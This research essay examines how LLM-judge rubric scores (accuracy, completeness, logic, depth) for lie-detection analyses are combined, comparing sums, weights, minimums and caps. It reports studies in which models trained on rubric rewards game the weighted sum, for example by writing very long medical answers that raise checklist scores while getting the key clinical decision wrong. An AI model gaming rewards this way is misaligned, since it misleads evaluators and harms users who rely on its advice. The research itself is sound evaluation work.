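Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers roughly as examiners B and C did, and none consistently scored them as low as examiner A did. Three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But almost all of that gap came from the one question that included the disputed answers. On the other two questions together, agreement was 0.75 among the models and among the examiners. High agreement among judge models can therefore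 mean that they interpret an unclear rule the same way, though three disputed answers are too few to show how common this is.

The 2024 rubrics leave similar gaps. For example, they don't specify whether an analysis that never mentions an innocent explanation has a "noticeable" logical gap. Separate scores at least show where the graders disagree. All three Thai examiners accepted the disputed conclusions as correct, but a single score of 1 or 7 doesn't show this.

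### Sorting bad answers into types

Some researchers count types of failure instead of giving scores. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to do this for mathematics problems that 12 models had answered in 11 languages. The main type was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices an important part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Another was "reasoning drift", in which a later step goes wrong after a good start. A judge model looked for evidence of each type, and a program then checked the types in a fixed order and assigned the first that matched.

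Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one type, so the results depended heavily on the order of the tests. Collapse made up from 26.4% to 76.4% of failures, depending on which test came first. Swapping two tests changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models.

The same thing could happen with analyses of lies. Suppose that of 100 bad analyses, 30 contain only factual errors, 20 contain only logical errors and 50 contain both. A researcher who checks the facts first would report that 80% of the failures are factual, while one who checks the logic first would report that 70% are logical. Giving each analysis a separate score or label for every dimension avoids the problem.

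Separate labels still need clear definitions. Native speakers agreed almost perfectly with Beesetty's judge model about which answers were wrong (0.93), but hardly at all about which failures were collapses (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well (0.66), so people shared some understanding of the category. When Beesetty gave the judge the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Anyone who compares a judge model with human graders should therefore give both the same wording, as Chen and colleagues did.

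### What a 6 means

Chen and colleagues add the four scores to get a total out of 40. This treats a point on one dimension as equal to a point on any other, but the score bands differ between dimensions.

| Score | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Logic | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Basic |
| 6 | Moderate | High | Good | Good |
| 8 | High | Very high | Good | Good |
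| 10 | Very accurate | Exceeds completeness | Excellent | Extremely deep |

A 6 for factual accuracy means an analysis has "noticeable inaccuracies", whereas a 6 for logic means it is strongly coherent with few gaps. An analysis that scores 6 on all four criteria therefore has a more serious problem with its facts than with anything else, even though its scores are equal. Adding the scores also penalizes inaccuracy less than it appears to at this level, because a 6 is easier to get for accuracy than for logic.

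The mismatch should raise accuracy scores relative to logic scores. This fits the scores of the human annotators, who used the same bands and most often gave their highest score to factual accuracy, but the mismatch can't explain why GPT-4 scored all eleven models highest on logic.

It is also unclear how closely judge models follow the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent, and left the descriptions unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating once the number is converted back. On a ten-point scale, Gemma 4 31B repeated its score 95.6% of the time when it graded again with the normal scale, but only 62.3% with the reversed one. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

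When GPT-4 gives a 6 for factual accuracy, the score may reflect the rubric's label, "moderate", or just the sort of quality that usually gets a 6. Readers therefore can't correct the mismatch between the rubrics' bands by converting each score into its label. It is better to rewrite the rubrics so that the bands have the same boundaries and comparable descriptions, then grade again.

### Four ways to combine the scores

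Even with matching bands, somebody who wants a single number has to choose a rule.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sum | accuracy + completeness + logic + depth |
| Weighted sum | a × accuracy + b × completeness + c × logic + d × depth, where the weights a, b, c and d add up to 1 |
| Minimum | the lowest of the four scores |
| Cap | min(sum, limit) if accuracy is below a threshold; otherwise the sum |

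Here are two hypothetical analyses of Zhang's answer. The careful one states that he used the skates and explains what he conceals by saying "someone", but it misses the injuries and hardly discusses his motive. The inventive one covers all the reference points but adds six false claims, including that a witness filmed Zhang and that Xie named him in a confession. It combines them into a coherent account of why he chose his words.

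| | Careful analysis | Inventive analysis | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 8 | 2 | |
| Completeness | 6 | 8 | |
| Logic | 7 | 8 | |
| Depth | 5 | 8 | |
| **Sum** | 26 | 26 | Tie |
| **Weighted sum** (accuracy 0.4, others 0.2 each) | 6.8 | 5.6 | Careful |
| **Minimum** | 5 | 2 | Careful |
| **Cap** (limit of 15 if accuracy is below 5) | 26 | 15 | Careful |

The two analyses get the same sum, although the second would be dangerous if a prosecutor used it. The weighted sum ranks them correctly, but only because of the weights chosen. With 0.1 for accuracy and 0.3 for each of the others, the inventive analysis would score 7.4 and the careful one 6.2. Even with the original weights, an analysis that scored 2 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would get 6.8 and tie with the careful one. Giving accuracy more weight makes it harder for high scores elsewhere to offset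 false claims, but still possible.

The minimum does prevent it, but it ignores three of the four scores. An analysis with 5 on every dimension would tie with the careful one. The minimum would also make the 2024 benchmark largely a test of depth, since nine of the eleven models got their lowest average score from GPT-4 on depth.

A cap makes one dimension a requirement and lets the others count once an analysis has met it. That suits accusations, where false evidence can do harm that good prose doesn't repair. Its weakness is that a one-point difference can change the total sharply. If the inventive analysis had scored 5 for accuracy instead of 4, with its other scores unchanged, its total would have jumped from 15 to 29. Judge models often differ by a point when they grade the same text twice. Several thresholds with gradually rising limits would make the jumps smaller.

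The choice of rule matters less for ranking whole models. Taking the minimum of the average scores GPT-4 gave in the 2024 results produces the same order as the sum, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GLM-4-9B change places. Doubling the weight of accuracy swaps those two models, and also Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The four averages are so closely correlated that almost any rule gives a similar ranking. The differences show up in individual analyses, so a benchmark should apply a minimum or a cap to each analysis before averaging. Suppose a model writes one analysis that scores 2 for accuracy and 8 for depth, and another that scores the reverse. Both averages are 5, so the minimum of the averages is also 5, although the same rule would give each analysis at most 2.

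Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good answers from bad ones more widely on one criterion than on another, which gives the first more influence on the total. Excluding ChatGLM2-6B, which came last by a long way, the models' average scores from GPT-4 in 2024 ranged over 2.18 points for depth and only 1.47 for factual accuracy. Depth therefore did more to separate the models, although nobody had decided that it should. The models may really have differed more in depth, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

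### MISID's cap

MISID, the benchmark of social strategy games, applies a cap to its hidden-intent score. Lin and colleagues limit that score if the model gets the player's role completely wrong or gives the wrong verdict on whether the player lied:

Hidden-intent score = min(limit, original score) if the role score is 0 or the verdict is wrong

A model that identifies only the player's team gets partial credit for the role, so it avoids the cap if its verdict is right. Lin and colleagues introduced the cap to suppress reasoning that sounds logical but isn't grounded in the facts. They don't give its value.

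The cap is meant to keep a model from getting credit for inventing reasons. Suppose a player lies about a secret alliance. A model that believes the player may still write a fluent paragraph about the player wanting to look trustworthy, which would fit almost any statement in such a game. A judge model could easily score that paragraph well. Checking the verdict against a label that the judge did not produce can reveal that the explanation starts from a mistake.

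The argument against the cap is that it makes the scores depend on each other. Suppose a model always earns 60 for hidden intent before the cap, the cap is 20, and half of the model's verdicts are right. If it always gets the roles right, only wrong verdicts trigger the cap, and its average is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20, or 40. If a new method raises verdict accuracy to 70% without changing the explanations, the average rises to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48. A reader would mistake this 8-point increase for an improvement in understanding hidden intent.

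The cap also lowers the score for good reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict. A model might correctly work out that a player wants to protect an ally, and reasonably conclude from the available evidence that the player's statement was true. If the statement was a lie, the model loses credit for having understood the player. Reporting the score both with and without the cap would address most of these objections and require no extra grading.

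The 2024 task has no verdict that could trigger such a cap, though a version with honest statements added would have one. Even then, factual accuracy would be the better trigger, because a false claim is a fault in the analysis itself, whereas a careful analyst will sometimes reach the wrong verdict.

### When the scores become training rewards

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number for each answer, so researchers who train models on rubric scores have to combine them. Their results show what happens when a model has a strong incentive to exploit the rule for combining scores.

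In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, another language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled them by importance. One version of the reward was a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In another version, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

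The single score worked best overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". The argument that an overall score dilutes each criterion assumes that the judge weighs the criteria in fixed proportions, but a judge giving an overall score can also treat one failure as decisive. Under the weighted sum, an answer that misses an essential criterion can more than make up for it by meeting four optional ones, since 4 × 0.3 is 1.2.

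Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list of criteria for every question. It did worse because it left out what particular questions required. The 2024 benchmark's rubrics for factual accuracy, logic and depth are similarly generic, so they would probably make poor training rewards without criteria written for each case.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can reward worse answers. Researchers trained a small model to give medical advice and rewarded it for each criterion it met. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, that test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

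The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Editing the untrained model's answers to mention a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length was not the main cause of the loss. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the model recovered about a third of the loss. For yes-or-no criteria, this is the minimum rule applied within each group. Their full method also rewrote the groups and added to each a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0.

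That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so combining the scores better recovered only part of the loss. A judge model, rather than the doctors themselves, applied the doctors' criteria. In creative and other writing tasks, however, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

Two other methods also restrict compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) in effect caps the whole reward at zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for dependencies between criteria, which a simple sum ignores. In Zhang's case, explaining what "someone" conceals makes sense only if the analysis has established that he used the skates, so an analysis that gets this fact wrong shouldn't earn full credit for the explanation.

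A benchmark creates these incentives only once developers start choosing prompts or training data to raise its total. Under the 2024 sum, the easiest way to do that would probably be to list more plausible motives, which could gain more points for depth and completeness than it lost for accuracy.

### When to leave the scores unsummed

The four scores should stay separate if somebody will act on them. A developer who knows only that a model scored 26 overall can't tell whether to work on its facts or its explanations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, makes this point about single scores in general. In *Autorubric* (2026), feedback on which criteria an AI peer reviewer was failing helped to raise its score from 0.47 to 0.85. Separate results also show where judges are weak. The same study found that judges recognised 70% of the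 answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy.

The four scores should also stay separate when readers have different needs, as an officer and a prosecutor do. Publishing all four for each analysis lets each reader apply their own rule. Readers who see only the sum have to accept equal weights, along with whatever influence the bands and the judge's severity give each dimension.

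A single number is reasonable for training, or for choosing which of several analyses to show a user. The researcher should then fix the rule for combining the scores before seeing the results, and publish the separate scores next to the total. For accusations of lying, a cap based on factual accuracy seems the best of the four rules, provided that applying it depends on a check against the case file and not only on a judge's impression.

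If the grader can't tell the four dimensions apart, it is more honest to report the average of their scores as a single measure of overall quality until better rubrics or a better judge can separate them. Averaging also reduces random error.
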